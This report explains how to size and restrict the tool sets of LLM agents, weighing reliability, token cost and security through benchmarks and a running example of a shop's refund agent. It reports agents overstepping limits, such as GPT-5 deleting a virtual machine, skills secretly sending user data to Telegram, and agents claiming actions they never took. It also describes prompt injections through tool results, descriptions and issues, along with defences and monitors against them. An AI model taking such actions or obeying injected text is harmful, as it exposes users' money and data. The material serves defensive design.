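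If each call succeeded 98 percent of the time, the agent would answer the question about seven orders correctly 85 percent of the time. Halving the number of calls would raise that to 92 percent, while making each call 99.5 percent reliable instead would raise it to 96 percent. Developers can therefore make a long job more likely to succeed without merging any tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's account of Arcade's work, rewriting tool descriptions alone cut errors roughly tenfold in Arcade's own nightly tests.

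Real agents can do better or worse than this arithmetic predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 frontier and open models on simulated web services, with jobs of up to 20 linked subtasks. The models passed 93 percent of single subtasks and 74 percent of 20-subtask chains, or 61 percent if chains that no model ever passed are included. Multiplying the pass rates of the separate subtasks predicts only about 41 percent, so the agents did far better than they would have if their errors were independent.

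Repair probably explains some of that difference, but the multiplication also overstates how hard the test was. Each chain had one final goal, and the graders checked an earlier subtask only if the result depended on it. Successful runs on the 20-subtask chains took a median of 14 calls, so agents evidently skipped unnecessary work. Most failures also had little to do with the calls. In 77 percent of failed runs, the agent made all the right changes but got the final answer wrong, for example by leaving out a reference number.

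One error can also cause others, so a long chain of calls can fail more often than the arithmetic predicts. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks in which each result determined the next call. In six-step tasks, the small model Llama 3.1 8B got 57 percent of calls right when given a correct history, but only 18 percent when it had to build on its own earlier calls. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, made no errors in 298 steps.

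The original scoring exaggerates the fall in accuracy. After a model made one mistake, its later calls counted as correct only if they matched a reference sequence it could no longer work out, and none of 869 such calls did. Noorain and colleagues then rescored the calls by whether each followed correctly from the value the model actually had. By this measure, an earlier mistake lowered accuracy by about 15 percent in Llama and 32 percent in the other small model they could measure.

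Compounding is also easy to overstate as a cause of failure. In *Less Is More* (2026), an agent that chained tool calls to answer questions about program code got 25.0 percent right, compared with 58.3 percent for another method using the same model. If each step succeeded 90 percent of the time, a chain of 4.8 steps, the agent's average, would succeed about 60 percent of the time, which is consistent with a large loss from chaining. But the study did not isolate compounding as the cause, and it reported other problems, such as agents that kept gathering context without ever answering.

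An agent can repair a failed call only if it notices the failure. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of scientific tools, the median model responded to only 32.9 percent of error signals. One 8-billion-parameter model averaged 16.55 calls per task and solved 23.4 percent of them, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and solved 41.3 percent. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) similarly found that agents recovered by using the information in new results, not simply by calling tools more often. The shop can help by returning specific error messages, such as "Refunds above 150 euros go to staff", so that the agent knows what to do next. A message like "request failed" may lead it to repeat the call.

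Agents seem to be weaker at planning than at making individual calls. *PSE* (2026) split an agent's work into planning, choosing an operation and filling in its arguments, and replaced Anthropic's model Opus with the smaller Haiku in one part at a time. Success fell each time, but most when Haiku did the planning. With the tools for the agent's subject area and descriptions of workflows that had succeeded, Opus went from completing 29 percent of tasks to 55 percent, and Haiku from 5 to 38 percent. Primitive tools leave more of the planning to the agent, so a developer who chooses them should at least describe the usual order of steps.

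### Tokens and delay

A model normally rereads its whole input before each decision. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes the consequence for tools that each cover one endpoint: a job of *n* steps needs *n* requests and typically *n* decisions by the model, with the tool descriptions sent again each time. The results of earlier calls pile up too. If the descriptions take *D* tokens and each call adds *h* tokens, the model reads this many in total, counting the turn in which it writes its answer:

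(n + 1) × D + h × n(n + 1) / 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) puts a structured call at 80 to 150 tokens and its result at 50 to 150, so 200 is a reasonable value for *h*. If each of the shop's four descriptions takes 200 tokens, *D* is 800. The eight-call answer about seven orders then uses 7,200 + 7,200 = 14,400 tokens, not counting the ticket and the standing instructions. If a single call returned all seven orders in 600 tokens, the answer would use 2,200.

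Many models can request several calls in one turn, and the seven order lookups don't depend on each other, so the real difference may be much smaller. Calls can't be requested together when each one needs the previous result.

For a large server, the tool descriptions matter more than the calls. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* gives 80 tools as typical for a server such as GitHub's and estimates that the descriptions a server sends at the start take 2,000 to 55,000 tokens. Developers can avoid most of those tokens by loading descriptions only when the agent needs them, or by letting a program make the calls. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) found that letting a program make the calls reduced time, tokens and turns at similar quality, except on some tasks that involved three servers.

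Security checks also add delay. Surapani and colleagues estimate that a database can check a fixed permission in microseconds, but that weighing the task, the chain of delegation and the source of each argument may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, checks on 200 calls would add 20 seconds. The shop's checks are the fast kind because its server only compares an amount with a limit or looks up an order's status.

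### The same functions as ten tools, four, two or one

Few studies change the size of the tools and keep everything else the same. Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, did so with 81 scenarios from nine fields, including farming, warehouses, healthcare and smart homes. They offered one set of functions in four ways:

- 8 to 10 tools, one for each operation;
- four tools, for checking status, acting, configuring and analysing;
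- two tools, one that reads and one that writes;
- one tool for everything.

Nine models attempted every scenario three times with each set, for 8,748 runs in all. The models had 0.27 to 20.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

| Tools offered | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs with no tool call | Runs ending in an error | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
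| 8–10 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 10.2% | 12.9% | 33.0 s |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 10.7% | 11.4% | 31.0 s |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 14.6% | 14.1% | 30.4 s |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 28.2% | 15.8% | 25.1 s |

Eight of the nine models completed the most tasks with four tools. Agents were fastest with the single tool, but partly because they often answered without calling it. In the shop, an agent that did this might tell a customer that her refund was on its way when nobody had issued it.

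One smart-home scenario shows why fewer tools don't always mean fewer calls. The user asks for the full night security routine: lock the doors, set the living room to night mode, start the camera, check a sensor, review recent events and create an alarm rule. With one tool per operation, this takes eight calls. With four tools it takes three, because `set_room_mode` replaces several commands. With two tools or one it takes five, because the model names most of the operations in an argument but still has to request them separately.

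The models were usually better at choosing a tool than at filling in its arguments. They chose most accurately with two tools but completed more tasks with four. Part of the low score for arguments with 8 to 10 tools reflects agents that stopped too early, because Paschalides and colleagues counted every argument of a missing call as wrong. The models averaged only 1.0 to 3.7 calls per scenario, even though some scenarios needed up to ten.

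The winning design has a flaw for a developer concerned with security, because one of its four tools, `manage_automation`, takes an `action` argument, like the `manage_order` tool that the shop decided against. Another of the four, `set_room_mode`, reduces the number of calls without that flaw. Because the design contains both kinds of tool, the results can't show how much of the gain came from merging steps that belong together and how much from putting different actions behind one name. The study also didn't measure attacks or any other security outcome, and its servers were simulated and gave fixed responses.

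The models were also all far smaller than frontier models. Those with 8 billion parameters or more gained 15.0 percent from the move to four tools, and the smaller ones gained 17.7 percent, so the benefit hardly shrank with model size within that range. APIFlow-Bench covers frontier models, but all of them used the same seven tools, so it can't show which toolset size suits them best.

### When the agent needs to see the middle of a job

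The best tool size can change from one step to the next. *CIPO* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares primitive tools with "composite skills", each of which runs a recurring series of calls, such as listing a folder and then reading a file. At points in a task where the agent could use either, the composite skill gave a better result in 37 percent of cases and the primitive tool in 21 percent. The two were about equal in the other 42 percent.

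A composite skill saves decisions when its series of steps fits the job. It does worse when the agent needs to see a result partway through, or when the job doesn't need every step. Li, Wan and colleagues trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to choose between composite skills and single steps. Compared with ordinary training on the same skills, this raised task success from 29.3 to 36.5 percent, counting partial successes, and the agents made about 15.5 percent fewer decisions than if they had requested every step separately. When the researchers let the collection of skills grow without limit, success fell to 31.8 percent, because many skills overlapped.

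These agents kept their primitive tools throughout. A developer who removes those tools for security needs another way to handle the cases where they work better. One option is for the server to return the reason it stopped. When something fails, CIPO's skills return their partial results and a record of each step. `refund_order` could likewise return "this order was never paid for", so that the agent can write a sensible reply without controlling the payment.

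Tools can also fit one job so closely that they are useless for the next. *The Tool Illusion* (2026), a study of agents that work on websites, found that tools that were too task-specific often made agents less useful, and that agents rarely or never called some of the complex ones. Every unused tool still uses tokens and needs a row in the worst-case table.

### Choosing among 18,000 tools

Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *TheMCPCompany*, tested very large numbers of narrow tools. They simulated a software company and turned the endpoints of its services into more than 18,000 tools, nearly 17,000 of them for Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Six models attempted 175 office tasks in three ways: with a web browser, with a search function that could find any of the tools, and with only the few tools that each task needed, which the researchers had picked by hand. Two of the models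 show the range:

| Model | What the agent had | Score (of 100) | Steps | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Web browser | 50.24 | 28.75 | $2.20 |
| GPT-5 | Search over all tools | 52.32 | 19.39 | $0.85 |
| GPT-5 | Only the tools needed | 54.45 | 17.54 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5-mini | Web browser | 33.36 | 31.74 | $0.41 |
| GPT-5-mini | Search over all tools | 32.11 | 29.27 | $0.26 |
| GPT-5-mini | Only the tools needed | 49.33 | 22.33 | $0.17 |

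Narrow tools saved money in this test because an endpoint does one thing and returns one result, whereas a browser makes the model read whole pages and click through menus. Having to search for the right tool lowered GPT-5-mini's score by 17 points but GPT-5's by only two, and newer models may lose even less. Every model scored best with the short list of tools, so the safest set was also the most effective in this test. The shop can give its agent such a list because it knows the job in advance.

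Esfandiarpoor and colleagues examined tasks that GPT-4.1 completed with the short list but failed when it had to search for tools. In half of them, it found the right tools but didn't follow the instructions, for example deleting only some of the code repositories it was supposed to delete. In a third, it chose a similar but wrong tool, such as one that posts to a channel when the task called for a private message.

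GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 each completed nine of the ten Azure tasks that needed one specific action, but only one of the seven longer jobs, such as repairing a broken application. These models are more than a year old, and the longer jobs required diagnosis as well as more calls. GPT-5 also deleted a virtual machine by mistake, which it could do because the researchers had given it access to Azure's entire API.

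### Legitimate work the server refuses

According to Surapani and colleagues, evaluations of access controls almost always omit the false denial rate, the share of legitimate requests that a control blocks.

The number of tasks lost to these restrictions varies widely. ToolFence lowered task completion by 2 points, while the word-for-word rule blocked 16 of 50 legitimate tasks.

Each measure that Surapani and colleagues want reported beside the rate of prevented attacks has a counterpart in the shop:

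| Measure | What the shop would record |
|---|---|
| False denials | Refunds that customers were owed but the server refused |
| Delay | Seconds from opening a ticket to the reply |
| Approval burden | Requests that staff have to read each day |
| Authoring effort | Hours spent writing and updating tools and limits |
| Coverage | Share of the agent's possible actions that some limit applies to |
| Resistance to adaptive attacks | Attacks that succeed after the attacker has studied the limits |

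When a tool refuses a request, staff often have to handle it instead. Suppose three customers a day are owed between 150 and 310 euros, and staff need five minutes for each. The 150-euro limit then adds 15 minutes of staff work a day. Raising it to 310 euros would save that time but increase worst-case refunds from 3,000 to 6,200 euros a day. The shop can compare these figures when choosing a limit.

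Surapani and colleagues warn that developers bypass a controlled route when an uncontrolled one is easier to use. If the shop's staff had to wait weeks for each new lookup, someone might quietly give the agent `run_query` again, which would defeat the limits altogether.

### Comparing two designs on the same tickets

A developer can find the right size for a tool by running the same tasks on two designs. The shop might compare its current tools with a version where `get_customer` also returns the items, prices and delivery dates of the customer's open orders. The question about seven orders would then take one call instead of eight.

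The shop should work out the worst case for both designs first, since no saving in tokens would justify a much larger loss. Here the agent gains almost no new access, because it can already look up each of those orders by number. But the database login behind `get_customer` would need access to what people bought as well as their names and addresses, so a bug in that tool could expose more.

Next, the shop takes 200 past tickets for which staff recorded the correct outcome and replaces the customers' details with invented ones. It runs each ticket on both designs with the same model, instructions and settings. One run per ticket isn't enough because agents are inconsistent. In APIFlow-Bench, the models' scores differed by seven points when one success in five attempts was enough, but by 44 points when all five had to succeed. The shop could run every ticket five times and count it as handled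 if at least four runs were correct.

It should then compare the designs ticket by ticket. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) used this kind of paired comparison on written instructions for agents, with the task rather than the single run as the unit of analysis. Suppose both designs handle 170 of the shop's tickets, neither handles 8, only the combined lookup handles 16, and only the separate lookups handle 6. The totals are 186 and 176, but only the 22 tickets on which the designs differ help show which is better. If the designs were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6 would still turn up about 5 percent of the time, so the shop has fairly good but not overwhelming evidence for the combined lookup. It may also find no clear winner. In the 2026 study, changing the instructions' level of detail had small, uncertain effects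 that varied with the model.

An agent can finish a task with more permissions than it needs, or keep to the minimum and fail the task, so a single measure that requires both is useful. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026), which tested agents that choose permissions on a screen, counted a run as a success only if the agent finished the task and selected the minimum permission every time. The score is the average of *S* × *L* over all runs, where *S* is 1 for a finished task and *L* is 1 for minimum permissions. An agent that finishes 90 percent of its tasks and keeps to the minimum in 90 percent could score anywhere from 80 to 90 percent, depending on how often both failures occur in the same run.

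If the shop applied a similar rule to the data its agent reads, the combined lookup would break the rule whenever a customer with several open orders asked about only one. The shop might accept this because the extra data belongs to the person who will receive the reply. It would have less reason to accept a tool that also returned the staff's private notes.

The shop should also run its attack tests on both designs, and let the tester rewrite each attack after seeing how it fails. It needs to repeat the whole comparison when it changes the model, because a design that helped a weaker model make fewer mistakes may not help a stronger one.

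## Many narrow tools or a few general ones

The shop can show its support agent all four tools at once. An assistant for the shop's office staff would be harder to build this way, because it might have to handle stock, suppliers, deliveries, advertising and accounts, and could easily need 60 narrow tools. The developers could keep all 60 without making the model read every description. Or they could give the agent a shell, which runs any command, or a code runner, and rely on the system around it to contain the damage.

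### Loading descriptions when the agent needs them

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* described an agent connected to five services, including GitHub and Slack. Their 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens before the user asked for anything. The agent's most common failures were choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when two tools had similar names.

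Anthropic's remedy is a search tool. The developer still registers every tool but marks most of them as deferred. The model starts with the search tool's description, which takes about 500 tokens, and perhaps the descriptions of the three to five tools it uses most. When it needs another tool, it searches, and the system adds the few descriptions that match. Anthropic says this cuts token use by 85 percent. In its internal tests with large sets of tools, accuracy rose from 49 to 74 percent with Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 percent with the newer Opus 4.5. Anthropic expects less benefit for agents with fewer than ten tools, such as the support agent.

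Having the agent search for tools doesn't reduce its authority. If an attacker injects a request for a payment, the agent can find the payment tools by searching. The attacker might also include a tool's exact name and arguments, so that the agent can try calling it without searching. To keep the agent from using a hidden tool, the server has to reject calls to it.

With GitHub's MCP server, the access token limits what an agent can do, whether or not the server hides the tools the agent can't use. According to GitHub (2026), the server reads the scopes of an older type of token and hides any tools those scopes don't cover. With the newer fine-grained tokens, it shows every tool, and GitHub's API rejects calls the token doesn't permit. Hiding a tool saves the agent from attempting a call that would fail.

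A search also makes tool descriptions more important, because the agent finds tools through them. In *AgenTRIM*, Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave agents six tools for the same job. One was malicious, and its description included phrases such as "praised by experts for its accuracy". Agents chose it much more often than the one time in six expected by chance. After the researchers' software rewrote all six descriptions plainly, the rate fell towards chance. The support agent doesn't face this risk because it uses only the shop's own server, but an assistant that searches other companies' tools does.

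### Letting the model call tools from code

In an example from Anthropic, a manager asks which engineers exceeded their travel budget last quarter. An agent with narrow tools fetches a list of 20 people, each person's expenses and the budget for each grade. More than 2,000 expense lines enter the model's input, and the model has to add them up. With Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, the model instead writes a short program that makes the same calls, does the sums and prints the names of the two or three people who overspent.

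On complex research tasks, this reduced average token use from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy improved by 2.9 points on one test and 4.7 on another. The approach also saves time, because the model no longer has to decide on each call separately.

The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what code can reach. When the program calls a tool, it pauses, and the developer's software receives an ordinary tool request marked as coming from code. The software carries out the call and returns the result. Limits on single calls therefore still apply. The shop's server would reject a refund of 180 euros and count smaller refunds against the daily budget.

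However, the agent can now make many more calls before the model or a person looks at the results. The shop based its first worst-case estimate, 90,000 euros, on ten calls a minute. A program making ten calls a second could issue 36,000 refunds of 150 euros in an hour, which would cost 5.4 million euros without the daily budget. With the budget, the worst case remains 3,000 euros a day.

The model also can't notice a mistake partway through, as it might if it read each result. Anyone who has to approve the program must read code instead of a one-line request.

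Developers can reduce these risks by choosing which tools the code may call. Anthropic has them opt in each tool separately, and recommends doing so for tools that can run in parallel or are safe to retry. The shop could let code call `get_order` but not `refund_order`. One short program could then look up a customer's seven open orders.

Calling tools from code can also protect the model from some injections. An instruction hidden in one of the 2,000 expense lines doesn't reach the model unless the program prints that line.

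### Exposing only what the current step needs

Some systems change the agent's set of tools during a task. Before deployment, AgenTRIM reads the agent's code to list its tools, runs the agent to check what each one does, and labels each tool by risk. By default, tools that make lasting changes are high-risk and tools that only read are low-risk. At each step of a task, AgenTRIM then works as follows:

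1. The agent proposes one or more calls.
2. If all the calls are low-risk, the agent keeps access to every low-risk tool. If all are high-risk, it gets only the tools it proposed. If they are mixed, AgenTRIM offers only the low-risk tools and postpones the high-risk calls.
3. A separate language model approves or rejects each high-risk call. It sees a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning.
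4. AgenTRIM updates the summary, and the next step begins.

Betser and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and compared it with a simpler filter that chooses the tools once, at the start of the task:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 71.1% | 60.4% |
| Tools chosen once | 4.6% | 62.8% | 56.9% |
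| AgenTRIM | 2.3% | 77.1% | 69.2% |

The agent probably completed more tasks because the running summary kept it focused on the task, since completion fell when the researchers removed it. The smaller GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, completed slightly fewer tasks when there was no attack, though its attack success rate fell from 35.9 to 2.9 percent. AgenTRIM also roughly doubled the cost and increased the average time per task from 4.92 to 8.84 seconds.

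Most of the remaining successful attacks used the same injection, which told the agent to visit a website. It worked about half the time, because fetching a page counts as low-risk and the second model never reviewed the call. Visiting a page can still leak data, so developers can label such tools as high-risk. But when Betser and colleagues gave every tool that label, the agent completed far fewer tasks.

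AgenTRIM relies on a language model to judge the riskiest calls, so an attacker might be able to fool it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use fixed rules instead, in a method they call risk-aware causal gating. Developers record what each tool needs before it can run, what it produces and how risky it is. For a risky tool, they also record an authorisation that must come first, such as a confirmed recipient for an email. At each step, the system looks for the sequence of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest score:

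score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A tool has a risk of 0 if it only reads, 1 if it makes a reversible change, and 4 if it takes an irreversible or external action. The setting λ determines how heavily the system weighs risk. At the default of 2, an irreversible action adds 8 to a sequence's score, so the system chooses a safe sequence even if it is seven steps longer. It shows the agent only the next tools in the chosen sequence, and hides any risky tool until its authorisation is recorded. For example, it never shows `send_email` to an agent that only has to summarise an email.

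The main test used 100 tools and a simulated agent that obeyed every injection if the tool it required was visible. With all tools visible, the agent could see 26 risky tools at each step, and every attack succeeded. With causal gating, it could see an average of 0.18, and no attack succeeded. The agent completed every task in both cases. Seven commercially hosted models also made no injected calls under gating.

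The zero follows almost directly from the test's design, because Iyer and Babu assumed that the server would reject calls to hidden tools. Gating also didn't cause any tasks to fail at the default setting, which is more informative. At a λ of 0.5, completion fell to 89 percent, because the system chose risky shortcuts and then kept the tools for them hidden.

When attackers could forge the authorisation, a quarter of attacks succeeded again. Causal gating also doesn't check arguments, so it can't prevent within-tool hijacking once `send_email` appears. In the test's email tasks, reading a message was enough to confirm the recipient of a reply. That would be a poor rule for the shop, because the attacker may have written the message.

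### Tool groups and read-only modes

A person can also choose the tools before a session starts. GitHub's MCP server divides its tools into toolsets, such as those for issues or pull requests. In July 2025 GitHub enabled all toolsets by default and presented choosing among them mainly as a way to help the model select tools and to save space in its input. GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* now lists five default toolsets. Users can add others, exclude individual tools or make the whole server read-only.

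A fixed setting still applies when injected text misleads the agent, but only if the agent can't edit the file that contains it. The setting also doesn't limit what the token permits, and an agent with a shell could find the token and use it directly.

GitHub (2025) also offers a lockdown mode for public repositories. It withholds issues and other content written by people without permission to change the code. This mode would have kept the malicious issue in Invariant Labs' demonstration away from the agent. It would also hide genuine bug reports from strangers, so it doesn't suit an agent whose job is to sort them.

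### The case for a few general-purpose tools

Many developers prefer to give an agent a shell, a query language or a code runner. Models are trained on huge amounts of code, so they can already use standard commands, but they haven't been trained on each company's custom tools. A narrow tool also builds in a developer's assumption about how to do the work, which may no longer hold for a better model.

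Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) describes changes to Claude Code's tools. An early version had a to-do list tool, and the program reminded the model of its goal every five turns. The reminders made later models stick to the list when they should have changed their approach, so Anthropic replaced the tool. Anthropic also stopped selecting relevant code for the model in advance and gave it a search tool instead. In April, Claude Code had about 20 tools, and its developers set a high bar for adding another because each one "gives the model one more option to think about".

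There is also a security argument for general-purpose tools. If a shell runs in a sandbox with no useful credentials and no network access, the agent can do little harm outside it, whatever command the model writes, including commands nobody foresaw. A security team can check one sandbox, one set of network rules and a few credentials more thoroughly than the code of several hundred tools. Narrow tools can give a false sense of safety if the agent has another way to reach the same service.

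Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, from December 2025, is a popular example of replacing many narrow tools with a few general ones. The web-hosting company had built an agent that answers employees' questions about company data. The old version had 17 tools for jobs such as finding tables, planning queries and checking syntax. The new one had two: a shell for reading files that describe the data and a tool that runs SQL. Both versions used Claude Opus 4.5.

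| Five test questions | 17 tools | Two tools |
|---|---|---|
| Answered successfully | 4 | 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | About 102,000 | About 61,000 |

One extra success in five questions is very weak evidence of better accuracy. The improvement in speed is more convincing, because even without the question the old agent failed, the average time fell from about 163 to 62 seconds.

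The old version could already run SQL, so removing the other tools gave the agent little or no new access to company data. The shell ran in a sandbox, and Vercel says elsewhere that the agent queries the data through a read-only schema. The example supports removing tools meant to help a model reason, but it provides no evidence about replacing a tool such as `refund_order`, which is meant to restrict what the agent can do.

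### A shell against a query language

In January, Braintrust (2026), a company that makes software for evaluating AI applications, published a test of the idea that a shell is all an agent needs. Goyal, in *Testing if "bash is all you need"*, describes three agents that answered questions about a collection of GitHub issues and pull requests. Each had a different way to reach the same data:

| Tools | Correct answers | Average tokens | Cost | Time |
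|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | 155,531 | $0.51 | 45 s |
| Shell | 52.7% | 1,062,031 | $3.34 | 401 s |
| Simple file search and reading | 63.0% | 1,275,871 | $3.89 | 126 s |

The first results understated how well the shell worked. Some commands timed out because of a performance problem, and five questions were ambiguous or had wrong expected answers. The gap narrowed considerably after the researchers fixed these problems. An agent with both SQL and a shell was then the most reliable, because it checked its query results against the files, but it used about twice as many tokens as the agent with SQL alone.

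This test is evidence against using a shell for everything, but it doesn't support single-purpose tools, because SQL is also general-purpose and no agent had a tool such as `count_open_issues`. Comparing SQL with a set of well-made narrow queries would be more useful to the shop.

Good documentation may matter as much as the choice of tool. MotherDuck's *Trust the agents you build on your data* (2026) describes a test of 40 questions about an invented company's data, in which an agent using SQL answered every easy question correctly but only 64 percent of the hard ones. Adding a 450-line guide to the company's business terms raised its accuracy from 50 to 73 percent. Vercel attributes its success to clear, consistent files, and warns that an agent with raw access to badly documented data will just produce bad queries faster.

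### Putting 2,500 endpoints behind two tools

Cloudflare, which provides security and other services for websites, has an API with more than 2,500 endpoints. Carey calculates in *Code Mode* that describing a separate tool for each endpoint would take 1.17 million tokens. Cloudflare's MCP server, released in February, instead has two tools that together take about 1,000 tokens. The model writes code for `search` to find the right endpoints in the API's documentation, then code for `execute` to call them.

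In Carey's example, a user asks an agent to protect a website from a flood of malicious traffic. The work takes four tool calls. The agent searches for the relevant endpoints, checks which settings they accept, and lists the site's existing rules. It can then inspect several sets of rules in a single program.

Cloudflare runs the model's code in a sandbox with no file system and, by default, no direct access to outside websites, so it doesn't have to rely on the model to behave. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* explains that the code receives a function for sending requests but never the credential. Users choose which permissions to grant when they connect the server, and Cloudflare limits the token to those permissions. An agent in this sandbox couldn't have picked up a stray token from a file, as the agent at PocketOS did.

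The same `execute` tool also works with endpoints that Cloudflare adds later. This reduces maintenance, but if an existing permission covers a new endpoint, a compromised agent can do more damage without anyone having approved a new tool.

### Harm inside and outside the sandbox

A sandbox protects the computer that runs the code. If an agent deletes every file in a disposable sandbox, the developer can start another. But when code in Cloudflare's sandbox sends a permitted request to delete a website's settings from a customer's account, the customer loses those settings even though the sandbox worked as intended.

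Cloudflare's documentation similarly warns that "Code execution does not replace authorization", and tells developers to enforce permissions and approvals in the tools that the code calls, or in the function that sends its requests. If a function checks the operation, object and amount of every request, the server accepts only a limited set of actions, as it would with narrow endpoints, even though the model sees one general-purpose tool.

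Suppose the shop replaced its four tools with a code runner that could send any request its existing credentials allow. The payment credential would still cap each refund at 150 euros. But the agent's code could skip or repeat steps in a refund, as an agent with primitive tools could. It could also exceed 20 refunds a day, because the shop's code enforces that limit, not the payment service. To restore these limits, the shop would have to put the rules of `refund_order` into the function that sends the requests.

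If the code could call only the shop's four existing tools, all the server's rules would still apply, and the shop would get most of the token savings. Developers can therefore give the model a general-purpose interface without giving it general authority over a service.

The case for a sandbox is much stronger when the agent only needs to analyse data. The shop could give an agent a copy of its sales records without names or addresses, let it run any SQL or shell command, and block all network access. A compromised agent could give the staff wrong figures, but it couldn't refund anyone or email the records to an outsider. Limiting which queries it can run would add little protection and make the agent less useful.

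### Foreseeing the work and maintaining the tools

Unlike a support agent's tasks, the questions a manager might ask about sales are hard to list in advance. Vercel describes moving away from a separate function for each business metric, an approach in which every new question could mean waiting for a developer to write another tool. Programming agents have the same problem.

Part of an unpredictable job may still be predictable. A programming agent may need to run any command while it edits a copy of the code, but it probably needs only a few operations on the company's live systems. Its developers can give it a shell in a sandbox for editing and narrow tools for the live systems, such as one that submits a change for review. They have to keep the credentials for the live systems out of the sandbox, or the agent can use them to bypass the narrow tools.

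Narrow tools take considerable work to maintain. Cloudflare began with separate MCP servers for its products, and Carey concludes that no collection of hand-maintained servers could keep up with the whole API. Vercel spent more time maintaining its agent's helper tools than improving the agent, partly because each new model required adjustments.

A limit on what the agent may do stays useful as models improve, while help with thinking can become outdated. Better models made Claude Code's to-do list a hindrance, but the shop would still want to cap refunds even if its agent used the best model available, and it would need to change the cap only when its business changed.

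The provider of a service is usually best placed to maintain narrow operations, because it knows what each endpoint does and can enforce the limits for every customer. If customers write their own tools, many of them can make the same mistakes.

Moving functions out of tools and into skills can also shift the problem instead of solving it. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) examined 68,312 publicly available skills and found that 6,590, or nearly 10 percent, took actions beyond what the user's task allowed or needed. One skill, meant to chart the user's working hours from local records, also included instructions for the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, along with details of the user's computer and command history.

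Wu and colleagues changed the skills so that such actions could run only when the user's task called for them. This reduced the number of excessive actions by 88.56 percent, and the agents still completed every legitimate task in the test. The remaining excessive actions, and the fact that a skill with a short description may contain a lot of code, are reasons to restrict the agent's network access and credentials as well.

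### Choosing a design

The number of tools matters less than where the harm would occur and which software could prevent it. In MCP-GRANITE, small models did best with a moderate number of tools, but a developer can't use that result to decide which actions to permit. The conditions below often occur together in one company, so the company might use a different design for each of its agents.

| Conditions | Suitable design | Where the main limits belong |
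|---|---|---|
| The same few tasks every day, with effects on customers or money | A few single-purpose tools, all visible to the model | The server's checks on arguments, credentials and budgets |
| Many known operations, of which each task needs only a few | Narrow tools with search, or groups that a person selects | A server that rejects every tool the session may not use |
| Jobs that read many records and change little | Code that calls narrow tools, with risky tools excluded | Each tool's own checks, and a budget that allows for the speed of code |
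| Risky actions that should follow a confirmation | A filter that changes the available tools at each step | The server, using confirmations that outside text can't forge |
| Unpredictable questions about data | SQL or a shell, on a read-only copy without unnecessary personal data | The database credential and a sandbox with no network access |
| Programming and other open-ended work on files | A shell for the files and narrow tools for live systems | The sandbox, with live credentials kept outside it |
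| A very large API that changes often | Search and a code runner | A narrow token, and checks on every request before it takes effect |
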